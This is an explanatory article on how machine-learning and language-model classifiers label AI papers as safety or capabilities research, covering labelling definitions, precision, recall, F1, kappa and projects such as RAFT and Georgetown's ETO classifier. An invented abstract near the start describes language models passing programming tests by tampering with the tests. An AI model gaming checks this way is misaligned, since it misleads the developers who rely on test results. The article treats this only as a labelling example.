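# Machine-learning and language-model classifiers for labelling AI research as safety or capability

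## What a safety or capability label is and how its accuracy is measured

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm or escaping human control. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems perform better or do more. Funders, governments and researchers often want to know how much work goes into each, and whether the balance is shifting. Nobody can read all the AI papers that appear in a year, so since about 2020 analysts have used software to sort them, either a classifier trained on labelled examples or a general language model given written instructions. The percentages they report depend on how they define safety and how often the software mislabels a paper.

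Classifiers are needed because authors and publishers do not reliably mark safety papers. The preprint repository arXiv, where much AI research first appears, has no safety category. Its subject list, *Computer Science*, puts robustness, explanation and fairness under machine learning, together with the rest of that subject. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, has one topic for fairness, safety and privacy combined. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built its own classifier partly because the field had no authoritative journal. A specialist journal, the Alignment Journal, began inviting papers in 2026, but counting its articles would miss a great deal of safety research. Its editors decline benchmark papers and evaluations that lack a theoretical advance, and they are unlikely to review work on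 governance. *An alignment journal features and policies*, written by the people designing the journal, describes a literature spread over workshops, preprints, technical reports and online forums.

### Topic, motive and effect

A safety label can record a paper's topic, its authors' motive, or its effect on what AI systems can do and how safely they do it. These come apart easily, as an invented abstract shows:

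> Language models sometimes pass programming tests by tampering with the tests. We present a grader that catches tampering during training. Models trained with our grader tamper half as often and complete 12% more tasks on a standard benchmark. Our goal is a coding assistant that developers can trust with longer jobs.

This is a safety paper by topic under many definitions, because it concerns models that game their reward. It is closer to capabilities research by motive, since the authors want a better coding assistant. Its effect fits both labels, because the models cheat less and also do more. If the authors replaced the last sentence with one about AI systems that deceive their supervisors, the motive label would change but the method and results would not.

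Real papers raise the same difficulty. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for work on interpretability, which tries to explain the inner workings of models. They left out a group of papers on "disentanglement", which trains models to map onto the real world more clearly, noting that this work helps interpretability but that researchers often pursue it for other reasons. Conversely, *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from human feedback, gives safety as its motive but concedes that the work "may also contribute to other capability gains". Stated motives are also open to doubt. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) points out that researchers have a reason to present capability advances as safety work when grantmakers favour safety.

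Effect is the hardest of these to label. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general ability that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. For example, training language models on users' preferences can make the models smarter, because users prefer smarter models. To find out whether a method improves safety more than capability, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring its effect on both, for instance on a safety score and on ordinary image-recognition accuracy. A classifier usually receives only a paper's title and abstract, which aren't enough to make these measurements. Most published labels record topic, sometimes with the motive as the authors present it.

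The capability label tends to be less clearly defined than the safety label. Most studies don't define capabilities research and apply the label to every paper not labelled safety. The capability class can therefore include both a proof in learning theory and an application of machine learning to crop disease.

### From a definition to a percentage

Most studies follow roughly the same course.

1. The analysts collect papers from a repository, a database or a set of conferences. This choice fixes the total against which they later express the share.
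2. They write a definition of safety, with rules for borderline cases such as privacy or the robustness of image classifiers.
3. People who know the field label a sample by hand. Safety papers are rare in most collections, so a small random sample may hold too few of them to test anything, and analysts often add likely candidates.
4. The analysts train a classifier on some of these labels, or write a prompt for a language model.
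5. They test the result against an expert-labelled set that played no part in the training or in the drafting of the prompt.
6. They run the classifier or prompt on the whole collection.
7. They divide the number of papers labelled safety by the total, usually year by year, and report the share.

ETO acknowledges that its figures come from a model that imitates the staff members who labelled the sample, and that those staff members followed a definition ETO wrote. A different definition would give a different percentage even if the model made no mistakes.

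A supervised classifier, which is trained on labelled examples, needs text converted into numbers. An embedding model does this by turning a title and abstract into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that related papers get vectors close together. In *SPECTER*, Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020) trained such a model on citations. Each training example contained a starting paper, a paper it cites and a paper it does not cite. If d₁ is the distance from the starting paper to the cited one and d₂ is the distance to the uncited one, training minimized max(d₁ − d₂ + 1, 0), which reaches zero once the uncited paper is at least one unit farther away. The trained model does not need citations, so it also works on papers that nobody has cited yet. A linear classifier can then label the papers. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Training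 on hand-labelled papers sets the weights so that safety papers score high and other papers score low. Analysts can also fine-tune the embedding model, which means adjusting it using the labelled papers. In either case, the classifier is trained on the labelled examples and not on the written definition, so any inconsistency among the human labellers affects what it learns.

A language-model annotator labels papers from written definitions. Analysts give a general model a prompt containing the categories, the rules for hard cases and one paper's title and abstract, and the model returns a label. Silva and Oduro (2026) labelled conference papers this way in *Whose Safety?* and call the definitions their main design decision. The prompt in *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of 144 workshop papers, tells the model to act as a strict classifier and to assign a paper to "Machine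 Ethics & Safety" if it primarily addresses subjects such as alignment with human values or safety guardrails. The method needs few or no labelled examples except for testing, but analysts must still choose the model, the wording of the prompt, the amount of randomness and how to turn the model's reply into a category. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how such choices can affect research conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models they tried led to a wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and high labelling accuracy did not remove the risk.

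Keyword search selects every paper whose title or abstract contains a term from a list. Citation clustering groups papers by their citation links and keeps the groups in which safety papers are common.

### Measuring the errors

Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 papers and found 100 on safety. A classifier then labels the same papers, with these results:

| | Classifier: safety | Classifier: not safety | Total |
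|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: safety | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Experts: not safety | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of papers labelled safety that are safety papers according to the experts, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of true safety papers that the classifier finds, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-safety papers that it wrongly labels safety, here 40 of 900, or 4.4%. Even with this low false-positive rate, a third of the papers labelled safety are not safety papers, because non-safety papers outnumber safety papers nine to one. How much such errors distort an estimate of the share of safety papers depends on the base rate, which is the true share in the collection.

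Plain accuracy, the share of all papers with the right label, says little here. The classifier scores 94%, but a program that labelled every paper "not safety" would score 90% and find nothing. Researchers therefore prefer F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for the table is 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it stays close to the lower of the two. For example, labelling all 1,000 papers as safety would give perfect recall but 10% precision, for an F1 of only 0.18.

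Each class has its own F1. For the "not safety" class, precision is 860 of 880 and recall is 860 of 900, so F1 is 0.97. Macro-averaged F1 is the unweighted mean of the class F1 scores, here 0.85. It gives a rare class the same weight as a common one, but a high score on an easy class can still raise the average. Here, 0.85 overstates how well the classifier does on the safety class.

*Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) makes a real comparison on the easier task of finding AI papers of any kind among arXiv's papers in computer science, mathematics and physics. Its expert labels were the categories that authors choose and volunteer editors review.

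| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 79% | 62% | 69% |
| Citation clusters | 89% | 72% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 89% | 87% | 88% |

The classifier had the advantage of training on the same kind of labels. It found 81% of papers from leading AI conferences, all of which should count as AI research, while keyword search found 50%. Safety research is harder to identify than AI research as a whole, because no archive labels it and people disagree more about what counts.

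Trained classifiers also did better than prompted models in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (Bezerra and Amancio, 2026), which tested them on labelling why one paper cites another. On two standard datasets, the fine-tuned classifiers reached macro-averaged F1 scores of 0.70 and 0.85, against 0.62 and 0.76 for the best prompts. Adding written definitions of the labels to the prompt raised scores on the second dataset by 0.095 for one model and 0.028 for another. All the prompted models were small, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, so the result is probably weak evidence about today's strongest models.

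F1 penalises a false positive and a missed safety paper equally, although a false positive raises the estimated share of safety papers and a miss lowers it. A classifier with a good F1 can therefore still make mostly one kind of error, which biases the estimate. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) reports a case in which choosing the language model with the higher F1 would have moved the final result further from the one that human labels gave.

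### The decision threshold

Most trained classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and the analysts choose the threshold above which a paper counts as safety. The table of 1,000 papers used a threshold of 0.5. With other thresholds the same classifier might give the following results:

| Threshold | Papers labelled safety | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 230 | 92 | 40% | 92% | 0.56 |
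| 0.5 | 120 | 80 | 67% | 80% | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 54 | 90% | 54% | 0.68 |

Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision. The right setting depends on the purpose. Someone compiling a reading list may want high precision, while someone who plans to check every candidate by hand may prefer high recall. Choosing a threshold for estimating a share is difficult because the classifier would report 23%, 12% or 6%, depending on the threshold, for a collection in which the true figure is 10%.

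A language-model annotator that returns only a word has no threshold to adjust. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, found this limitation throughout the earlier studies they reviewed. To address it, they use the model's probabilities for the possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", as a score. The prompt's wording can partly substitute for an adjustable threshold. Silva and Oduro told their screening model to keep a paper as safety or ethics whenever it was unsure, which favours recall.

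### Agreement between labellers

Precision and recall treat the experts' labels as correct. To see how far two people, or two models, apply a definition in the same way, researchers compare their labels on the same papers. The share of matching labels overstates the agreement, because two labellers who guessed at random would also match quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

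Suppose two people label 100 papers and each marks 20 as safety. They agree that 12 papers are safety and 72 are not, so observed agreement is 0.84. If each had marked 20% of the papers at random, both would have said "safety" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them and "not safety" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On a common scale, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

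For the same rate of agreement, kappa is lower when one label is much more common than the other. If each person had marked half the papers as safety, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. Silva and Oduro had a second model repeat their judgement of whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper. The two models agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46, because 77% of the papers were judged to have such an aim and much of the agreement could have arisen by chance. They also reported a value of 0.79 for Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one label is much more common. In the example of 100 papers, chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, which gives an AC1 of 0.76.

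Neither statistic shows that the labels are correct. Two language models trained on similar text may give the same abstract the same wrong label, and a human who reviews only their disagreements will never see that paper.

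## Early classifiers built from the safety community's own reading lists

Two early attempts to make software recognise AI safety research relied on papers that people in the field had already collected for their own use. Both drew on a database that Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released in December 2020. One team turned it into a test for language models, and another extended it and trained a classifier to find similar papers on arXiv.

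Riedel and Deibel compiled the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* to help donors judge research organisations by their output and to give later reviewers of the field something to build on. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The first version held about 930 items on the safety of such AI. About 360 were papers, books and reports from 2016 onwards by 17 organisations with some focus on safety, including DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This was the only group they tried to cover fully, and the rest were older works, blog posts and papers from elsewhere. To find material, Riedel and Deibel asked the organisations what their staff had written, emailed some authors, searched Google Scholar and took references from existing reviews and bibliographies.

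### The motive test

To enter the database as safety research, a work had to meet four conditions:

1. Concern about transformative AI directly motivates the work, and the work helps to ensure that such AI turns out well.
2. It has substantive content on AI safety, "not just AI capabilities".
3. Its intended readers are researchers, so popular articles and recruitment pieces do not count.
4. It passes a low bar for seriousness. Anything that arXiv would accept passes, while a blog post needs some standing in the community.

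Riedel and Deibel did not require peer review. They generally left out work on self-driving cars and included work on the foundations of decision theory for very advanced AI.

The first condition excluded most papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, such as a photograph with a few changed pixels. This research is relevant to safety because it is hard to trust a system that is easily fooled. But Riedel and Deibel judged that the researchers were mostly pursuing better performance or the safety of present-day products, and they thought there were far too many papers "merely relevant to safety" to include them all. They excluded a paper if its authors would probably have written it even without any concern about transformative AI.

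That rule is hard to apply to an abstract, which usually gives a problem, a method and a result. The reader has to infer why the authors chose the problem, then guess what they would have done if nobody had worried about transformative AI. The wording doesn't settle the matter, because a paper need not mention transformative AI under the rules. Riedel and Deibel added this provision to avoid penalising researchers who avoid the subject for appearances' sake. They acknowledged that judging motive is subjective.

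In the comments on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that the database favoured certain employers. It included AugMix, a paper led by Dan Hendrycks, but left out Hendrycks's paper from the same year on common corruptions and perturbations, which had four times as many citations. Steinhardt said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. Steinhardt suspected that a focus on motive leads people to rely on an organisation's "branding", but admitted to being biased because some of the neglected work was by close colleagues.

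Riedel agreed that this could happen, but thought the answer was to exclude more papers. Riedel considered Hendrycks's papers borderline and thought that they, like most of the similar DeepMind papers, would probably exist without any concern about transformative AI. Steinhardt replied that by this standard most of the papers from DeepMind and from the Center for Human-Compatible AI would also have to be excluded. Riedel then explained that "motivation" meant that a topic was unusually likely to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI, and had nothing to do with the authors' altruism. This test differs from the written rule, because a paper could be very useful for safety even if somebody would have written it anyway.

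Steinhardt's best example was verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a neural network will behave correctly for a whole range of inputs. Steinhardt expected that the database would have included papers on verification if a few MIRI researchers had written them and other academics had ignored them. Instead, two early papers by other groups had attracted many academics to the subject, and it seemed odd to exclude those papers for having succeeded. Riedel answered that MIRI's authors would have explained the connection to transformative AI, which would have made the connection easier to see, or might have tricked a non-expert into seeing more of one than there was. After looking at the abstracts of the two papers, Riedel could not tell, "as a layman", that they were notable.

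The exchange shows that the database's labels depend partly on how authors describe their work, and that the two people who assigned them did not consider themselves technical experts. This matters for everything later built on the database. The two had thought about the boundary more carefully than most, but a classifier that matched their labels perfectly would still be reproducing their judgement.

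### One of eleven tasks in RAFT

Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021), including Riedel, made the database one of the eleven text-labelling tasks in *RAFT*, a test for language models. They wanted tasks that somebody would otherwise pay a research assistant to do, such as spotting unfair clauses in terms of service or sorting bank customers' questions.

For each task, a system received the written rules and 50 labelled examples, chosen at random. It then had to label the remaining items, of which the safety task had 1,639. The score was macro-averaged F1. Alex and colleagues reported these results for the safety task:

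| Labeller | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, with examples | 0.656 |
| GPT-2, with examples | 0.612 |
| Crowd workers | 0.609 |
| GPT-Neo, with examples | 0.605 |
| AdaBoost | 0.556 |
| GPT-3, without examples | 0.362 |
| Always guessing the commoner class | 0.344 |

GPT-3 was by far the largest of the three language models. AdaBoost, an older method, combined 100 small decision trees and used counts of words and short phrases as input.

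Safety papers made up roughly half of the test, as the score of 0.344 in the bottom row implies. If the more common class makes up a share p of the items, always guessing it gives that class a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). The other class has an F1 of 0, so the mean of the two is p / (1 + p), which equals 0.344 when p is about 0.52. In most real collections, safety papers are rare. A classifier that labels two-thirds of each class correctly would score about 0.67 on a balanced test like this one, slightly better than GPT-3. In a collection where only 2% of papers concern safety, the same classifier would wrongly label a third of the other papers as safety, and only about 4% of the papers it labelled safety would be safety papers.

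### What GPT-3 learned from the examples

GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Alex and colleagues shortened the texts to fit the rules, some labelled examples and the new paper into that space. They left out authors' names and web addresses. GPT-3 then gave a probability for each label.

They chose the settings by running trials on the 50 labelled examples, hiding one at a time and asking GPT-3 to label it. For the safety task, replacing a generic instruction with the specific rules raised the score only from 0.462 to 0.480. Choosing examples that resembled the new paper, instead of random ones, raised it to 0.696. The score was lower with 49 examples in the prompt (0.586) than with five (0.672), perhaps because the texts had to be much shorter to fit. These figures are rough because they come from only 50 papers, but the full test gave a similar result.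 With the rules and no examples, GPT-3 did barely better than a program that always guesses the same label.

One explanation is that GPT-3 was bad at following long instructions. Without examples, it also did worse than constant guessing on average across the eleven tasks. Another explanation is that the rules do not fully determine the labels. The published examples in the *TAI safety research* dataset give this some support. "How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?" is labelled as safety research, but it estimates the risk that a physical event such as the formation of a microscopic black hole will destroy the Earth, and its abstract does not mention AI. "Economics of the singularity" has the safety label but no abstract, so a labeller would have only the title and publication details. A *New York Times* article about researchers who try to make AI behave is labelled "not TAI safety research",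 presumably because it is journalism.

The papers without the safety label include some capabilities research, such as a method for learning control tasks from images with less data, but also papers on procrastination, retirement from unemployment and the rarity of intelligent life in the universe. Riedel and Deibel had imported these papers from other people's reviews and bibliographies and then rejected them. The task therefore measures how well a labeller can predict which papers the two compilers kept, and only loosely tests the ability to separate safety from capabilities research.

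### Why crowd workers scored below GPT-3

Across the eleven tasks, the crowd workers averaged 0.735 and GPT-3 averaged 0.627. The workers scored higher on eight tasks and lower on three, including the safety task. They had the same rules as GPT-3 and could consult all 50 examples and search the web. Workers who passed a qualifying round labelled 100 papers from the test, and the most common answer among five workers became the crowd's label.

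Alex and colleagues attributed the result to the workers' lack of specialist knowledge. GPT-3 also beat the workers at recognising sentences in which a court overturns an earlier decision, which takes legal expertise. The explanation is plausible, because someone who has never heard of MIRI or the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers post their work, would struggle to tell whether worry about transformative AI motivated a paper on reward functions. GPT-3 had at least been trained on a great deal of internet text.

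GPT-3's lead over the workers was 0.047, but the workers' score rests on only 100 papers and has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so the size of the gap is uncertain. GPT-2, a much weaker model, matched the workers here but scored only 0.121 against their 0.607 on sorting bank queries. Most likely, neither the people nor the models did well at labelling the papers. Alex and colleagues did not test specialists, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from ignorance and how much from inconsistent labels. Untrained labellers are a poor check on a safety classifier, even with detailed rules and dozens of examples.

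Later systems improved on some of these scores. Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, fine-tuned a much smaller model than GPT-3. They rewrote each task as a question with a missing one-word answer, such as "yes" or "no", and trained several models to fill the gap, using differently worded versions of the question. They used those models to label the unlabelled test papers, then trained a final classifier on the resulting labels. This method averaged 0.696 across the eleven tasks, well above GPT-3, but scored 0.638 on the safety task, slightly below GPT-3 and slightly above the crowd workers.

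*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reports a larger gain. Its method, T-Few, trains a small number of parameters added to a model already trained on many other language tasks. T-Few scored 0.736 on the safety task and averaged about 0.76 across all tasks, compared with an average of 0.735 for the crowd workers. Fifty examples were therefore enough for it to predict the compilers' choices better than GPT-3 had. All of these models are years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current language models can do with the same rules.

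### Kirchner and colleagues' classifier

In Riedel and Deibel's counts, the number of technical safety papers from the organisations they covered fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. They could not explain the fall and warned against drawing strong conclusions from their data. One cause may have been that organisations had not yet heard about their staff's latest papers, and another that reviews cannot cite papers that appear after them. Reading lists compiled this way tend to be thinnest for the most recent year, which can look like a decline in research.

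Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) ran into the same problem in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They were collecting research on alignment, which they described as the field dedicated to ensuring that AI benefits humans, and they included AI governance. Their count of arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019, while posts on the Alignment Forum kept increasing. They suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to find them.

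Their positive examples were 707 arXiv papers. The core was Riedel and Deibel's collection, to which they added papers from two other bibliographies, papers mentioned in the Alignment Newsletter (a digest of research for people in the field), and papers they found themselves. They removed papers that were not about alignment but did not publish detailed rules for deciding what counted. The negative examples were 1,679 arXiv papers that the positive examples cited but that were not on the list.

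The embedding model SPECTER turned each title and abstract into a vector, and a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, gave each paper a score between 0 and 1. Kirchner and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of the papers and tested it on the other 20%.

The classifier's reported AUC was 0.75. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen alignment paper scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At 0.75, the classifier put one in four such pairs in the wrong order. SPECTER may be part of the difficulty, because it is trained to place a paper close to the papers it cites, and the negative papers here were ones that the alignment papers cited.

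The classifier did better on two further tests, but neither shows how often it would be wrong about an ordinary AI paper. It rejected nearly all of 1,000 recent papers on quantum physics, which is easy to distinguish from any kind of AI research. It also gave high scores to posts from the Alignment Forum, but the forum's authors and readers belong to the community whose papers supplied the positive examples.

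Kirchner and colleagues then ran their classifier on every paper in arXiv's artificial-intelligence section. Most scores were near 0, with a smaller group near 1. They set the threshold at 0.75 after looking at how forum posts scored and reading some of the papers. This added 4,621 papers to their dataset, more than six times the number they had started with. They did not report precision or recall at this threshold, so we don't know how many of the 4,621 are alignment papers.

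With these papers included, the apparent decline after 2019 disappeared, and the number of alignment papers on arXiv rose about as fast as the number of forum posts. This fits the suspicion that the original list had missed recent work, but it is weaker evidence about how fast alignment research was growing. The artificial-intelligence section was expanding, so a random sample of a fixed percentage of its papers would also have grown. Kirchner and colleagues reported counts and did not calculate what share of AI research concerned alignment.

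The boundary of safety research was probably looser in this dataset than under the motive test. When the original papers and posts were grouped by topic, the most frequent authors in the group named "agent alignment" were Sergey Levine, with 55 papers, and Pieter Abbeel, with 34. Both are known mainly for teaching robots and other agents to act, and some of that work is capabilities research by most definitions. One of Riedel and Deibel's examples of "not TAI safety research" is a reinforcement learning paper that Abbeel co-authored.

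### Circularity

Riedel and Deibel's database drew on Victoria Krakovna's list of safety resources, the annual reviews by a writer known as Larks, and the Alignment Newsletter. Kirchner and colleagues extended it with later versions of the same three sources. A classifier trained on these lists learns what the safety community reads. A paper that these few readers overlooked had little chance of becoming a positive example in either project.

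If an alignment paper on the list cites an important verification paper that the list omits, the verification paper becomes a negative training example under the scheme Kirchner and colleagues used. The classifier then learns to give low scores to similar papers, some of which may be safety research that the compilers also missed. This could plausibly happen with Riedel and Deibel's list because they were strict about including work on robustness and verification, which alignment papers are likely to cite.

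Vocabulary adds to the problem. A control engineer might prove that a learning system steering a chemical plant will never enter a dangerous state. The abstract might use terms like "invariant sets" and "constraint satisfaction" and never mention alignment or human values, so the classifier would probably give the paper a low score. Leaving it out could be correct under Riedel and Deibel's definition, because the engineer may have no interest in transformative AI, but it would be an error under a broader definition of safety, such as research that prevents AI systems from causing harm.

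Testing on held-out papers from the same list cannot reveal this kind of error. If the list lacks a certain type of safety paper, the test set lacks it too, so the classifier can miss the whole type and still have high recall. A better check would be to have people label a random sample of the full collection using a written definition, without seeing the classifier's scores. This would still miss papers outside the collection. Kirchner and colleagues searched only the artificial-intelligence section, so they would have missed a robustness paper listed only under machine learning.

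Still, the classifier was not confined to papers the community already knew, as its thousands of additions show, and an embedding can group papers that use different words for similar ideas. Its original purpose was to help alignment researchers find things to read, and a bias towards what they already read does little harm there. It also does little harm in Riedel and Deibel's database, which was mainly meant to inform donors about particular organisations. The bias matters when somebody uses such labels to estimate how much safety research exists. Missing safety papers with unfamiliar vocabulary makes the estimate too low, while including capabilities papers that resemble the reading list makes it too high. Neither project measured the size of either error.

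## Georgetown's classifier for AI safety articles

CSET's staff wrote their own definition of AI safety research rather than starting from the safety community's reading lists. They labelled almost three thousand articles and built a classifier to apply the definition to English-language AI research as a whole. ETO, which publishes CSET's data, used the results to estimate that about 2% of AI research concerns safety. The estimate depends on two classifiers, one that identifies articles about AI and another that identifies safety research among them.

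### Learning what counts as AI from arXiv

When CSET opened in 2019, its analysts had no reliable way to find AI research (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, 2024). Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) solved this problem in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* by using arXiv's subject tags, which authors choose and editors review. They counted a paper as AI research if it had any of six tags: artificial intelligence, natural language processing, computer vision, machine learning, multi-agent systems or robotics. About one in ten of the million papers that arXiv received from 2010 to 2019 had at least one of these tags.

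Dunham and colleagues trained a classifier on embeddings from SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to predict whether a paper had one of the six tags. On papers held back for testing, the classifier had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.85. A list of 100 keywords had a precision of 0.76 but a recall of only 0.43. CSET had written the keywords in 2019, and their F1 was 0.61 on papers from that year but 0.35 on papers from 2010. The classifier's F1 was also lower for early years, at 0.64 for 2010 and 0.88 for 2019. The researchers attributed this largely to the small number of early papers in the training data.

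An advantage of this method was that CSET did not have to define AI itself. The tags reflected the judgement of thousands of authors, and new papers would keep the definition up to date. CSET later replaced SciBERT with SPECTER and ran the classifier on its Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of over 280 million scholarly articles from several databases.

The same method could not work for safety, because arXiv has no safety tag to learn from. Toner and Acharya used citation clusters instead. They began with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers used a safety keyword and at least half were about AI. They cut these to 13 by reading titles, then read a random sample of abstracts from each and dropped every cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. The eight remaining clusters contained 15,197 papers. These were enough to describe how research on robustness or interpretability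 had grown, but not to estimate safety's share of AI research reliably. Toner and Acharya acknowledged that every cluster included some papers they would not call safety research, and that many safety papers were probably in clusters they had not selected.

### A broad definition

For a classifier that judged one article at a time, CSET needed a definition and labelled examples. Its definition covers research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". The central idea is that a system may behave differently in use than it did in the laboratory, because the data have changed or because somebody is attacking it. ETO published the definition with rules of thumb, which include the following:

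| Usually counts as safety | Usually does not count |
|---|---|
| Robustness to attacks, noisy data and unfamiliar conditions | General gains in accuracy or efficiency |
| Explainability | Most privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Unwanted bias in systems or their data | Arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean |
| Alignment with human values and intentions | Research agendas and studies of AI research |
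| Specifying rewards correctly | Most public policy research |
| Monitoring, control, testing and verification | AI used to solve other fields' safety problems, such as crime |

Safety must be the main subject of the article, so a short impact statement at the end of an unrelated paper is not enough. The side effects must come directly from a deployed system, which excludes an article on how AI might eventually destabilise governments. If the developers' intentions are unclear, the labeller assumes they did not want anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. For instance, a labeller can assume that the makers of self-driving cars do not intend them to kill people. When an article's subject or relevance to AI is unclear, the labeller should answer "not safety".

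This definition doesn't depend on the authors' motives, so its boundary is very different from Riedel and Deibel's. A paper on making image classifiers robust to altered pixels counts even if its authors have never thought about transformative AI. A research agenda for controlling superhuman AI would normally be excluded, though Riedel and Deibel would have included it. ETO describes its definition as broad by design and warns that readers who care mainly about longer-term risks may have a different body of research in mind.

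Some of the rules are hard to apply. AI governance research can count as AI safety when it concerns interventions that affect how systems perform, such as better training for developers. Public policy research usually doesn't count, because it tends to address the incentives of other people who might make AI safer. A paper about auditing could fall into either category. Robustness is also difficult to separate from ordinary accuracy, since a robust model stays accurate when conditions change. ETO partly addresses this by treating a paper as less likely to count if it presents benchmark gains as the main evidence of its value.

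### Turning rules into labels

ETO describes how it built the classifier in its *Documentation* for the Merged Academic Corpus. Staff collected articles that might concern safety from the corpus's AI articles and from recent safety-related conferences, workshops and repositories. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety or not. Other CSET researchers, working from the same definition, independently labelled 256 of these articles and agreed with the staff's labels on 75% of them.

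ETO used weak supervision rather than training the classifier directly on these labels. In weak supervision, many imperfect rules produce the training labels. Each rule, called a labelling function, marks an article as "safety" or "not safety", or gives no label. Software then combines the results into one label per article. Analysts can therefore label thousands of articles without reading them.

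The build had five steps:

1. ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the 2,806 labelled ones. It assigned 15% of the combined set to development, 15% to validation and 70% to training.
2. Staff developed rules using the development set, with some suggestions from Snorkel Flow, the software platform they were using. They kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on that set.
3. They ended up with 83 rules. Of these, 69 looked for keywords, text patterns, publication venues or ranges of publication years. The other 14 depended on which cluster an article belonged to, where the clusters came from a model of the words in titles and abstracts.
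4. The platform combined the rules' votes into a weak label for each article.
5. ETO trained a logistic regression on the weak labels, using software that chose the model's settings automatically.

At least one rule voted on 99% of the development articles, and the average article received 5.3 votes. The rules contradicted each other on 10.5% of the articles. Some rules use the year of publication, which is unusual in a classifier meant to identify a subject and could affect the trends that ETO reports.

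An invented abstract shows how the software can settle a conflict:

> Object detectors for self-driving cars often miss pedestrians in fog. We train a detector on adversarial examples that imitate fog. The resulting detector is more robust to bad weather and achieves state-of-the-art accuracy on three benchmarks.

Suppose that four rules vote on this article and the rest abstain. The rules and their reliability are also invented.

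| Rule | Vote | Chance that the vote is right | Odds that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract contains "adversarial examples" | Safety | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| Abstract contains "robust" | Safety | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| Abstract contains "state-of-the-art" | Not safety | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| Article is in a cluster on object detection | Not safety | 80% | 4 to 1 |

A simple count gives a tie, so the software needs to give more weight to the more reliable rules. Assume that each rule is equally reliable for safety and non-safety articles, that the rules make their mistakes independently, and that the two kinds of article are equally common. The odds that the article concerns safety are then:

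(9 × 4) / (3 × 4) = 3 to 1

This 75% probability gives the article a weak label of 0.75 for safety. It would count as a fairly likely safety article in the logistic regression, though a less certain one than an article on which all the rules agreed.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only one article in ten concerned safety, the odds before any votes would be 1 to 9. The four votes would raise them to 1 to 3, and the weak label would fall to 0.25. The rules' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because papers that mention adversarial examples usually also mention robustness. Treating the two terms as independent evidence overstates the case for safety. Real weak-supervision software estimates each rule's reliability partly from how often it agrees with the others, so its calculation is more complicated.

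Because the regression learns patterns in the weak labels, it can also classify articles that no rule votes on. But the staff's labels influence it only through the rules. If several rules share a mistake, such as voting "safety" for every paper that mentions statistical bias, the regression will probably learn it too.

### Validation results

ETO tested the finished classifier on the validation set. For articles that the staff had labelled as safety, it reported these scores:

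| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Precision | 73.1% |
| Recall | 79.8% |
| F1 | 76.3% |
| Macro-averaged F1, both classes | 82.5% |

The macro-averaged score implies an F1 of about 88.7% for non-safety articles.

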